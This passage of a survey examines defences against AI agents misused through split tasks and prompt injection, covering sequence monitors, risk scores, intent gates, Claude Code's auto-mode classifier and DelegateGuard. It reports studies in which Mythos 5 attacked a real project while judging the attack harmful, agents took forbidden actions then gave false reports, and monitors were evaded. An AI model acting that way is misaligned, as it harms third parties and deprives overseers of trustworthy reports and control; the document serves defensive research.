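If the company wants the agent only to check records, it can let the agent read the table and post a report to a fixed internal page. The first step then succeeds, and the second fails because the agent isn't allowed to write to the shared folder. But staff also need to make backups and collaborate.

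Assigning the three jobs to three agents may not solve the problem. The backup agent could copy the list to the shared folder, and the collaboration agent could invite the outsider to that folder. Each agent would have only the permissions its job requires, but together they would still connect the table to the outsider. Whoever sets the permissions has to trace the whole path, as Miller and colleagues do when they check whether a group of programs is confined.

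The company could instead send backups to a private folder and allow outside invitations only to a separate folder for joint projects. An agent could then copy the list to the backup folder but couldn't invite an outsider there, because no agent has the right to share that folder. An outsider invited to the project folder wouldn't find the list there, provided no agent can copy customer data into it.

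If everyone has to use the same folder, the company can restrict the addresses that agents may invite, as ScopeGate restricts payout accounts. If the operator has approved only the auditor's address, the invitation to the outsider fails. The restriction works equally well against a malicious employee, a hijacked agent and an agent that decides to bring in a contractor. But it applies only to agents, so an employee who can invite people from a personal account can still do so.

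AgentCap's ban on combining permissions would be less reliable here. It could keep a hijacked agent from reading the table and inviting an outsider in one session, but it wouldn't stop a malicious employee who spreads those steps over three days.

An approved destination can still receive data it shouldn't. If the malicious employee works with someone at the auditor's address, the agent already has every permission it needs to leak the data. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that permission checks that ignore the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to an approved destination that outsiders can see.

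## Judging the whole sequence of actions

If staff need all three permissions in the customer list example, the company can still check how an agent combines them. A sequence monitor judges each action together with the earlier ones and infers the purpose from that record, so nobody has to declare it.

However, the same recorded actions can serve different purposes. A monitor can flag the three steps as suspicious, but it may need information from outside the record to tell theft from an audit, such as whose address the agent invited.

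### Rereading the history with each new request

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that split tasks are "surprisingly easy" to catch. They compiled DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models, each with a version split into harmless-looking subtasks. The split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

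Chen and colleagues' monitor is a small language model outside the agent. After each new request, it evaluates all the requests so far together, and it can step in once they add up to something harmful. With a carefully written prompt, it had a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than the guard model Llama Guard 4 and the reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It also remained effective when they mixed in many unrelated tasks and used automated attacks to look for weaknesses.

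An earlier workshop paper, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, was much less encouraging. On 50 agent tasks, the best monitors judged intent correctly up to 86% of the time, but adding unrelated harmless subtasks sharply reduced accuracy. More capable models weren't reliably better monitors, and neither simple prompt changes nor combining several monitors reliably helped. Chen and colleagues had far more data and put more work into the prompt, which may explain the difference. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025.

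A test with newer models largely supports the optimistic result. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, took the 582 harmful and 583 harmless split tasks for agents from DecomposedHarm and had Gemma 4, an open-weight model, play out each one as a full transcript with simulated tools. They also built transcripts of prompt injection from AgentDojo. They then set each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts and counted how many harmful ones it caught. These are the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor:

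| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split tasks caught | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole history | The intent of the tasks together | 95.6% | Could not meet the 10% limit |
| The whole history | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 99.7% |

Reading the history clearly helps, but a monitor with no memory still caught 78% of the split tasks, so many of them must contain a recognisably harmful step. DecomposedHarm is therefore an easier test than one made up of plans like the customer list theft, where every step is routine.

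The middle row matters for hijacked agents. In the harmless injection transcripts, the agent reads the same kind of planted instruction as in the harmful ones but ignores it. A monitor that looks for harmful intent anywhere in the conversation tends to react to the planted text in both cases, and this one's false alarm rate never fell below 63%. Having the monitor judge the agent's action instead removed most of the false alarms, with almost no loss of performance on split tasks.

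### When to step in, and what rereading costs

A monitor can also raise the alarm at the wrong time. In one 72-message transcript from Pramod and colleagues, the agent first commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. They counted a monitor's first flag as well timed only if it fell within that span. The monitor that judged the intent of the tasks together had a well-timed first flag on 17% of the split tasks, and the best monitor had one on 50%. Nearly all the badly timed flags were too early.

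The low scores are less damaging than they look, because an early alarm is better than a late one for preventing theft. Many of the early flags from the monitor that scored 17% came just one message too soon, on the request that the agent was about to act on. But others fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm and that an honest user might also take. The monitors also had trouble recognising refusals. When the agent declined at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts with most of the models tested.

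Rereading has a price as well. If a session has N messages of equal length ℓ and the monitor rereads everything after each one, it processes

ℓ + 2ℓ + … + Nℓ = ℓN(N + 1)/2

units of text. For 72 messages, that is 36.5 times as much as reading each message once. An operator can reduce the cost by checking only before actions, or by using a small model. Pramod and colleagues found that a model with only 2 billion parameters still separated harmful split tasks from harmless ones well, with an AUC of at least 0.90. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful transcript a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. On injections, however, the best approach fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the smallest.

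A single model produced all the transcripts, and language models labelled where the harm began. Pramod and colleagues caution that results on their benchmark don't measure how well the monitor would detect an attacker who tries to evade it.

### Keeping a running score

Session-risk scoring also takes earlier actions into account, but uses fewer resources. Each action adds points to a total, and a high total places tighter limits on what the agent may do next. In the Databricks post on slow-burn attacks, published on 14 July 2026, Sinha and Zaharia demonstrate this with an agent that reviews a company's vendors. It reads a checklist from a shared wiki, opens the vendors' documents and emails a summary to the reviewers. An attacker has added an instruction to the checklist to send a copy to an outside "compliance archive". Without a policy, the agent sends the copy, which discloses confidential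 pricing terms outside the company.

The policy in the demonstration follows a simple rule:

R_t = R_{t−1} + w(a_t), and the email tool is blocked once R_t ≥ 50

where R_t is the score after action t and w(a_t) is the number of points for that action. Opening a document adds 30. After two documents the score is 60, so the email tool stops working and the attack fails.

The rule doesn't distinguish between recipients, though. A normal review also involves opening documents and emailing a summary, so the policy would block the email to the reviewers too. Sinha and Zaharia suggest having the policy ask a person for approval instead, which lets the review go ahead after a delay. The threshold also allows some leaks, because an agent that has opened only one document has 30 points and can still email that document's contents to anyone.

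More elaborate designs track other things. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes monitoring trends, such as a rise in sensitive reads or in the number of data sources an agent accesses. In *SafeHarness* (2026), if more than 30% of recent actions break a rule, a language model must check every later action. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) records the data an agent has exposed, the permissions it has used and its repeated unsafe attempts.

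Scores based on which tools an agent uses are less reliable when honest and harmful work look alike. NEXUS had an F1 score of 0.86 on R-Judge, a set of agent transcripts, but only 0.59 on AgentHarm, where harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts often use the same tools. F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Hossain and colleagues conclude that such cases may need a check that considers the prompt or the intent, which would have some of the same problems as intent gates.

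Designers also have to decide how long a score should last. If it never falls, an agent that works all day will eventually lose access to its tools through ordinary activity. *FinHarness* (2026), a system for financial agents, lets its session score decay. One of the signals in *ClawSentry* (2026) counts recent high-risk events and drops those older than a set limit, which was 300 seconds in its benchmark. Counting only recent activity may be enough against a hijacker, who often has to finish before the agent's job ends, but a malicious employee can wait for the score to fall between steps.

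### Remembering a user's most suspicious prompts

The employee who spreads the theft of the customer list over three days also gets past any score that resets each session. One answer is to keep a record for each user. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, first tried having a monitor read a user's latest prompts. This worked when many of the prompts were harmful, but a user could ask enough harmless questions that the harmful ones were no longer among the recent prompts the monitor could read.

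They then built a buffer that selects prompts by harm score, regardless of when the prompts arrived. A guard model scores every prompt, and the system keeps the 30 highest-scoring ones from the user's whole history. With each new prompt, a language model checks whether the pattern in the buffer suggests misuse. If it does, the system refuses the user's further requests.

The buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama-3-70B was the judge. With a much smaller guard model trained on similar attacks, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the buffer seems to need a model that can interpret the prompts together. Llama-3-70B dates from 2024, and current models may do better.

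The buffer's advantage was greatest when harmful prompts were rare. When one prompt in 1,000 was harmful, at a setting that caught 90% of the harmful cases, 14% of the buffer's alerts were correct, compared with 0.3% when the guard model judged prompts one at a time. Even so, about six in seven of the buffer's alerts were false. The test was demanding because the "harmless" users also asked about hazardous biology, though they only asked questions that leading models will answer. Ordinary users would probably be easier to tell apart from attackers.

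The method relies on at least some of the pieces looking slightly worse than the user's other prompts. In the customer list example, "back up the table" may score no higher than anything else the employee asks for that week. If so, it would drop out of the buffer unless the score also reflected the data involved.

### Steps in other accounts, with other providers or in files

A per-user record fails if the monitor can't link two accounts that belong to the same person. This is less of a problem within a company, where employees usually log in under their own names. A public AI service has less information about who its users are. Brown and colleagues point out that switching accounts takes effort and can itself look unusual, and they suggest providers could verify identities or payment details more strictly.

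*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) measured how many fewer attacks a monitor catches when the steps are spread over several accounts, using cybersecurity competition tasks as stand-ins for misuse. An ordinary monitor caught essentially every attack at modest false-alarm rates when all the steps were in one conversation, but about 20% when they were in separate accounts.

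Their defence looks for related activity across accounts:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and puts it in a group with similar requests from other users.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or if enough suspicion has built up in its group, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations in the group together and decides whether to refuse the request.

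Because the last step is rare, about 99% of traffic had negligible extra delay. The system detected the attacks about 30% earlier than ordinary monitors did, before the most harmful stages. But its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and the experiments used at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, far fewer than a real service would have.

Grouping queries by meaning can miss parts of a plan that concern different subjects. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of someone building a robot, who might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They trained a small search model to find past queries that serve the same goal as a new one, even if the topics differ. A second model then judges the new query together with those past queries.

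They tested this on DecomposedHarm, with the queries reworded to make matching harder. On average, the top ten results contained 65% of the other pieces of the same plan, compared with 59% for the best general-purpose search model, which was more than 25 times larger. The judging model identified 50% of the harmful cases when given one related query and 77% when given five. With five, 91% of the cases it judged harmful were harmful. Given five random pieces of the correct plan instead of search results, it identified 78%, so better search alone would probably add little.

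Similar queries from other plans reduced accuracy more than the number of queries did. Among 50,000 real user queries, the search model's first result belonged to the right plan 96% of the time. This fell to 77% after Liao and colleagues added five look-alikes for each query. Harmful plans were harder to reassemble than harmless ones. With look-alikes and other competing plans present, the five search models they compared got the first result right for 51% to 62% of harmful queries and 88% to 96% of harmless ones.

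No provider can search another provider's records. If a user takes one step with another provider's model, or with an open-weight model on a private computer, that step is missing from the sequence. This matters less for the customer list, because the theft has to use the company's own table and folder, and the company can log access to both.

Files can connect steps even after the agents' conversation histories are cleared, as they did in DecompBench by Kothamasu and colleagues. If a monitor recorded on Tuesday that the shared folder now held customer data, it could flag an invitation to that folder on Wednesday without access to Tuesday's conversation. SafeHarness keeps this kind of record for an agent's memory, noting who wrote each entry, when, and what kind of source it came from.

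A note saved from one job can mislead an agent in the next. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) proposes a check that runs when the agent retrieves a memory and predicts, before the agent acts on it, whether that memory will cause a violation.

Extra history helps only if the monitor can use it. Pramod and colleagues describe an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent hid a side task across several proposed changes to a program. Only a monitor that kept track of suspicious signs as they built up caught the side task, while monitors that simply received more history missed it.

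### The privacy cost of linking sessions

To connect steps across sessions, someone has to store what people asked and search it later. Liao and colleagues list the questions this raises about consent, how long to keep the records, who may read them and who checks that the rules are followed. They also warn that a system might combine unrelated past questions into a plan the user never had. A novelist who gardens and has a sick relative might ask about poisons, fertiliser and drug doses in the same month.

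The designs differ in how much they intrude on users' privacy. A session score can be a single number that is deleted when the session ends. A buffer of 30 prompts holds much less than a full history, but it is designed to keep the ones that look worst, which may include a person's questions about drugs, illness or crime. Searching across accounts is the most intrusive, because the system may refuse someone's request partly because of what strangers wrote.

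Linking records is easiest to justify when they already exist and the system protects something specific. A company normally logs who opens its customer table, and employees can expect it to. Checking those logs for someone who copies the table and then invites an outsider adds little intrusion. Keeping and comparing the private conversations of everyone who uses a public chatbot is harder to justify, particularly because a determined attacker can move to another provider while ordinary users' conversations stay in the database.

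### Why most alerts are false

When misuse is rare, most of the alarms raised by even a good monitor are false. Suppose a service handles a million sessions and one in 10,000 is harmful. If the monitor catches 93% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, it raises 93 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones. These rates are invented, although the 93% matches Chen and colleagues' success rate.

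There are 100 harmful sessions, and the monitor catches 93. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which is about 5,000. The share of alerts that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f) = 93 / (93 + 5,000) ≈ 1.8%

where π is the proportion of sessions that are harmful, r is the proportion of those that the monitor catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. Only about one alert in 55 is real. At the 10% false-alarm rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed, there would be about 100,000 false alerts and roughly one real alert in 1,000.

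Even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful sessions would still raise 5,000 false alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless session in 11,000. The 91% precision that Liao and colleagues measured wouldn't hold for such a service, because harmful plans were far more common in their test.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of false alerts. If a slower and more thorough model reviewed the 5,093 alerts, kept 90% of the real ones and dismissed 98% of the false ones, 84 real and 100 false alerts would remain. The monitor that searches across accounts similarly runs its most compute-intensive step on only a small share of requests. To work well, the second check needs new evidence, such as whose address is on the invitation. If it reads the same transcript in the same way, it may repeat the first monitor's mistakes.

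The harm from false alerts also depends on how the company responds to them. Suspending 5,000 innocent users would do serious harm, but asking 5,000 people in a million sessions to confirm an action would be a minor nuisance. Confirmation works well when an agent has been hijacked or has strayed, because an honest user can say they never asked for the invitation. A malicious employee will confirm it, so the company has to send the alerts to someone else to catch that employee. Reviewing 5,093 alerts at five minutes each would take about 424 hours.

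## Whether a stated intent can be checked or believed

The four groups of proposals differ first in how much weight they give a stated purpose. When the employee in the customer list example declares a quality check and the agent reads the table, software can confirm that the action fits the declaration because it has a record of both. It can't check whether the declaration is true in the same way, because no record contains the employee's real aim. Intent gates check only whether the action fits the declaration, while sequence monitors and fixed limits on authority don't depend on the declaration being true.

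### Why nobody can confirm intent afterwards

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues that no check of intent can be definitive, even when the user is honest. Just before an action takes effect, a gate can predict whether it would keep to the rules, such as a budget or a list of permitted files, and whether it would do what the user wanted. The bill will later show whether a prediction about the budget was right, but nothing comparable can test a prediction about the user's wishes, because those are in the user's mind. Ratings and corrections are a poor substitute, since a user who likes the result may forgive an action they would never have approved.

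For this reason Bhatia and Neuman consider the term "verified intent" misleading. Other researchers had reached a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding whether a program has a particular behavioural property. Bhatia and Neuman don't rely on the theorem, because it presupposes a well-defined property and they deny that intent is one. Avoiding the theorem seems wise, since a gate has to judge only one proposed call at a time, not every possible program.

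A gate could settle for an estimate, letting an action through if its score for matching the user's intent is high enough. The designer then needs to know whether the scores are accurate. If they are, actions that score 0.9 satisfy

P(the user wanted it | score = 0.9) = 0.9

Suppose users accept 95 of 100 such actions. They may have wanted 90 and not minded the other five, or wanted 70 and failed to notice what was wrong with 25. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so the designer can't use it to decide where to set the threshold. Bhatia and Neuman call this the "calibration paradox" and leave it unsolved.

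One recommendation is for systems to report whether an action passes or fails the rules and, separately, give a score for intent that is clearly marked as uncertain. Irreversible actions should require a higher score. But if the threshold is too high, it produces constant confirmation requests, which people learn to approve without reading.

Bhatia and Neuman defend reporting a score that nobody can validate, on the grounds that it at least lets the user see the uncertainty. But they also warn that if one company passes a bare score to another, the recipient will tend to treat it as fact because it can't reconstruct the score. A user shown "87%" is in much the same position.

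### What the signatures in Verifiable Intent prove

Their test case is Verifiable Intent, an open standard that Mastercard developed with Google for purchases by AI agents. Mastercard announced it in March as a "tamper-resistant record of what a user authorized" (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*).

The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), gives the example of a user who wants a racket and some balls for under $300 from a shop called Tennis Warehouse. Three parties sign in turn:

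1. A credential provider signs a credential that links the user's identity and card to a key on the user's device. It lasts about a year.
2. The user's device signs the spending limit and the approved shop, and names the key that the agent must use. This authorization lasts between a day and 30 days.
3. The agent signs the final payment for the card network and the final basket for the shop, with matching codes that tie the two together. These signatures last about five minutes.

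Anyone who checks the chain can confirm that the user's device approved the limits, that the designated agent made the purchase, and that the payment belongs to that basket. Software can also check that the price and the shop are within the limits.

The signatures don't prove that the user would want this racket, or that the agent chose it for a good reason. If planted text on a web page steers the agent to a poor racket at $290, every signature is still valid. Under the specification, software can enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant, but the product name, brand, colour and size are for information only. Fourez's examples of what people might delegate include buying an item "in the right size", which the standard doesn't enforce.

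In a stricter mode, the user approves the exact basket and price, and that approval lasts about 15 minutes. This leaves the agent almost nothing to misinterpret, but the user has to be present.

Bhatia and Neuman consider the cryptography sound and object mainly to the name, because it could lead auditors, regulators and customers to believe that software has verified the purchase against the user's wishes. They offer no evidence that the name has misled anyone. Still, Fourez introduces the standard by asking how people can know that an agent "is doing exactly what we asked", and people can't know that from a signed price limit.

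### Treating the request as the definition

One reply to Bhatia and Neuman is that access control doesn't depend on what is in anyone's mind. A bank can carry out a customer's transfer without knowing the reason for it. If "intent" means only the conditions in an authenticated request, software can check an action against those conditions and confirm the result later. Zhu and Wang define intent this way for their intent certificates. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, expects "structured, portable evidence of user intent" to help resolve disputes over agents' payments. Such disputes usually depend on what the customer agreed to, which a signed record can show.

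This reply is largely right, and Bhatia and Neuman could accept most of it, because checking such conditions is what they mean by following rules. The reply also makes the calibration paradox less serious. People can read a request and mark what it permits, so designers can measure how often software reads it correctly, as Zhu and Wang did. Before the agent starts, designers could also ask users to write down which outcomes they would reject, so that a lucky result can't influence the answer.

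But requests are incomplete. "Clean up my branches" doesn't specify whether the agent may delete the copies that colleagues use, so somebody has to guess what the user meant. The definition also doesn't help against malicious users, because they write the request themselves.

### A classifier that never reads the agent's explanations

An agent can offer reasons to get an action past a check, and Anthropic decided to keep those reasons out of the decision in Claude Code's auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a classifier that approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Users were accepting 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped paying attention. The classifier checks most actions, including shell commands and web requests, but not reading files or editing them within the project.

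The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent writes because the agent might produce a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action. Anthropic also removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions.

When Anthropic put the agent's messages and the tool results back, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic restored both at once, so the test doesn't show how much the agent's persuasion contributed to the worse results and how much the extra text did. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested, because the user's own words are the classifier's only evidence of consent.

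The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but the share of overeager actions missed rises from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

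In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user, for example, asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which can overwrite a project's history. Nobody had deceived the classifier, and the difficulty was the one Bhatia and Neuman describe. Anthropic found no rewording of the classifier's instructions that fixed it without unacceptable drawbacks. These rates are for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may judge consent better.

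Removing the agent's words gets harder when agents delegate. A helper agent receives another agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so the first agent's decisions appear to have the user's authority. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when an agent delegates, while the original request is still available for comparison.

### Models that call an attack harmful and carry it out

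The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied the gap between what models say and what they do, using the July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The attack did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

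In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's running summary of its work, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

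With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked under conditions where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, which more often suspected a test of its alignment. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

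These results show that a model's answer to a direct question can be a poor guide to its behaviour during a long task. They don't show models lying about their plans, because the answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same summary. An agent's declaration that it will stay within scope may therefore be unreliable even if it is sincere. The answers were much better than the behaviour, though, so an operator might do well to ask a separate copy of the model whether a proposed action would hurt anyone, and block the action if the answer is yes.

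The explanations were less reliable. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Anthropic's coding assistant, although a human using that assistant could have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

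They interpret this as "motivated reasoning" in favour of finishing the task, though they had no access to training details that might explain it. They also cite an incident at Anthropic in which a monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's misconduct because the model's faulty reasoning made it look justified. This supports Anthropic's decision to keep such reasoning away from its classifier. The AISI experiments covered only cybersecurity exercises, so other kinds of work may produce different results.

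### False accounts of unauthorized actions

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tests whether agents tell the truth about what they have done. Its simulated tasks, such as exporting data or granting access, come in pairs that differ in one fact. For example, a line of policy permits the critical action in one version and forbids it in the other. The simulation records what the agent does, and a judging model compares the agent's final report with that record. About 90% of the reports the judge labelled false really were false.

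The table covers cases in which the agent had read the deciding fact before it acted. The last column multiplies the two rates.

| Agent | Took the forbidden action | False reports after doing so | Both, per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% | about 7 |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% | about 4 |
| Muse | 3% | 71% | about 21 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% | about 9 |

Gemma-4 broke the rules most often but reported its violations most candidly. A low violation rate therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent's own account is reliable.

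Some agents acted first and then asked for permission as if they hadn't done anything. When the approver refused, the agent reported that it had been unable to complete the action. Across 1,081 violations, 70% of the reports were false after such a request, compared with 8% otherwise. Part of this gap comes from differences between the agents, since Muse often made these requests and reported falsely about 70% of the time with or without one. After adjustment for the agent and the type of task, false reports were 2.8 times as likely after a late request. A reference monitor with its own log can detect late requests, because the log shows that the action came first.

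False reasons given before an action are more relevant to an intent gate. Fayyazi and colleagues examined 894 changes to customer records made by four older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a customer-service benchmark. Before 26% of the 227 changes that broke policy, the agent told the customer something false that made the change seem permissible, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. It never did so before any of the 667 permitted changes. An agent that had misread the booking date would make the same false statement, so the pattern doesn't prove deceit. Either way, a gate could catch such a statement by checking the date in the booking system.

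The researchers also applied a simple statistical test to the models' internal activity just before they wrote a tool call. The test distinguished forbidden actions from others with an AUC of 0.94, and a monitor that read the agent's written reasoning did equally well at that point. When the researchers told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, internal activity predicted false reports better than the monitor did, with an AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.65. Internal activity gives researchers a partial view of an agent's internal state that they don't have of a user's mind, though they need access to the model's internals.

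The test detects whether the agent believes an action is unauthorized. At first it missed injected instructions signed in the user's name, because the agents believed the user had written them. It caught these attacks only after the researchers recalibrated it on examples of them. It would probably also miss the theft of the customer list, since the malicious employee really does authorize all three jobs.

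### KAIJU: taking the declaration away from the model

In *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026), intent is a number set by whoever or whatever starts the task, so the system never has to rely on the agent's own account of its intent. Guerin and Guerin argue that letting a model set its own intent would amount to letting it approve its own actions. A routine scheduled job runs at level 0, which allows the agent only to observe. A human operator normally starts work at level 1, which also allows changes, and an explicit override raises the level to 2.

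The author of each tool rates the impact of its actions on the same scale, with 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. A call to tool t with inputs p by user u goes ahead only if

t ∈ S, I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c) and C(t, p, u) = allow

S is the list of tools the operator permits, I is the impact, σ is the intent level, and c is a cap the operator can set for the tool. C is the answer from an outside service that decides who may use which resource. In one example, a user working at level 1 asks the agent to delete a temporary file. Deletion has an impact of 2, so the gate blocks it and reports only that the step failed. Guerin and Guerin withhold the reason so that the model can't use refusals to find the limits of the policy.

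KAIJU's intent has little to do with purpose. In the example, the user wanted the file deleted and said so, but the gate checked only the level. This kind of intent is easy to check because it is a limit on authority, which also makes it a sound control on hijacked and straying agents, provided the tool authors have rated the impacts correctly.

In the customer list example, a scheduled quality check at level 0 could read the table but couldn't copy it. A malicious employee working at level 1 could read and copy it, and could also invite the outsider if the tool's author had rated an invitation as an ordinary change. Then only the outside service could stop the theft, by rejecting the address. Guerin and Guerin measured speed and task completion on 40 queries but didn't test the gate against attacks.

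### What a declaration is worth when lying pays

The value of a declaration depends on how well it predicts what the agent does next, particularly when an honest one would lead to a refusal. If V means that a harmful action follows and D means that the declaration was innocent, then

P(V | D) = P(D | V) × P(V) / P(D)

Suppose 10 of 100 tasks will end in harm and the other 90 all have innocent declarations. If five of the harmful tasks also have innocent declarations, then 5 of the 95 tasks with such declarations will end in harm, or about 5%. If all ten do, the figure is 10%, the same as without declarations. How much an innocent declaration lowers the chance of harm therefore depends on P(D | V), the share of harmful tasks that begin with one.

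None of these experiments measured that share when a false declaration would have benefited the agent. AISI's researchers asked models for opinions about an attack, and no permission depended on the answer. The false reports in Fayyazi and colleagues' main experiment came after the action, and the agents in the customer-service data volunteered their reasons.

A direct test would offer an agent a higher score for something outside its task, such as copying a restricted file. The agent would have to declare its plan first. In half the runs, a gate would refuse any plan that included the copying, and in the other half, the plan would not affect the agent's permissions. If the agents that later tried to copy the file had omitted this from their plans much more often when the gate was active, declarations would be less reliable when permissions depend on them. A parallel test could assign people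 a secret harmful goal and have them write the requests. Because the experimenters chose the goal, they would have the ground truth that Bhatia and Neuman find missing in ordinary use.

The agents would also have to believe that the test was real work, because a model that suspects a test may declare its plans honestly for that reason alone. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs in AISI's larger evaluation, but later Anthropic models considered this much more often.

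## Whether narrow permissions stop a plan made of permitted steps

Splitting a plan can also get around limits on authority. In the customer list example, the agent already has permission for all three steps. Narrow permissions stop a split plan only if they leave out a permission that every version of the plan needs.

### What a DelegateGuard grant contains

*DelegateGuard* puts this to the test with a reference monitor for agents that hand work to other agents. Each agent acts under a grant, written

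G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

- h is the holder, the agent that may use the grant;
- p is the purpose, written as a path such as "contract.summarize/format";
- L is the set of labels on the data the holder may move, such as "confidential contract";
- O is the set of operations, such as reading or transmitting;
- S is the set of sinks, the places to which the holder may send data;
- d is the number of further levels of delegation allowed;
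- r records whether someone has revoked the grant.

An action has its own actor, purpose, operation, labels and sink, marked here with the subscript a. The monitor allows it only if

h_a = h, p_a ⪯ p, o_a ∈ O, L_a ⊆ L and s_a ∈ S

and if the grant and every grant above it are still active. The symbol ⪯ means "the same purpose or one below it in the path". When an agent creates a grant for a helper, the helper's purpose, labels, operations and sinks must lie within the agent's own, and d must be smaller. This is the attenuation rule again, applied to each part of the grant.

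Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract. The first agent may send text to the user and to internal storage. It passes the formatting to a helper, whose only permitted sink is the reply to the user. The contract contains a planted instruction to send the restrictive terms to an outside web address. If the helper tries to follow it, the monitor blocks the transfer because that address isn't among the helper's permitted sinks, and the helper can't create a new grant that includes it. If the user cancels the task, the helper's grant ends too, even if the helper hasn't started work yet.

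Trusted software sets the agent's initial permissions based on the user's task. After that, the agent's stated purpose can cause a refusal but can never add a permission.

### Attacks that stay inside the grant

Any correct monitor will refuse a sink that isn't on its list, so the more informative test mostly uses attacks that don't request one. Its 26 attacks fall into six families, two of which request authority that the grant lacks. In the other four, the agent stays within its permissions but games the purpose label, omits the label on secret data, passes a secret through memory shared with another agent, or hides a secret in a message to a permitted sink. A leak counts only if the secret reaches a place the attacker can see.

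| Check | Leaks in 26 attacks | Honest tasks blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| List of allowed sinks | 3 | 0 |
| Rules on where labelled data may go | 3 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |
| Output monitor that blocks any message containing the secret | 0 | 4 |

The attacker gained nothing by manipulating the purpose label. An agent can pass the purpose test by adding any ending to "contract.summarize/", but the data labels and sinks in its grant stay the same. In these cases, the limits on data and destinations provided the protection, and the purpose field contributed little.

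All three leaks under DelegateGuard came from code review, where the agent's job is to post a comment in a public repository. A hijacked agent can put details of an undisclosed security flaw in that comment. The output monitor stops this, but it also blocks the confidential summaries that users ask for.

DelegateGuard did no better than a plain list of allowed sinks on these attacks. It did better in a separate test of ten unauthorized actions, refusing all ten while the list permitted them. In five, an agent tried to act after its task had been cancelled, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to an allowed sink.

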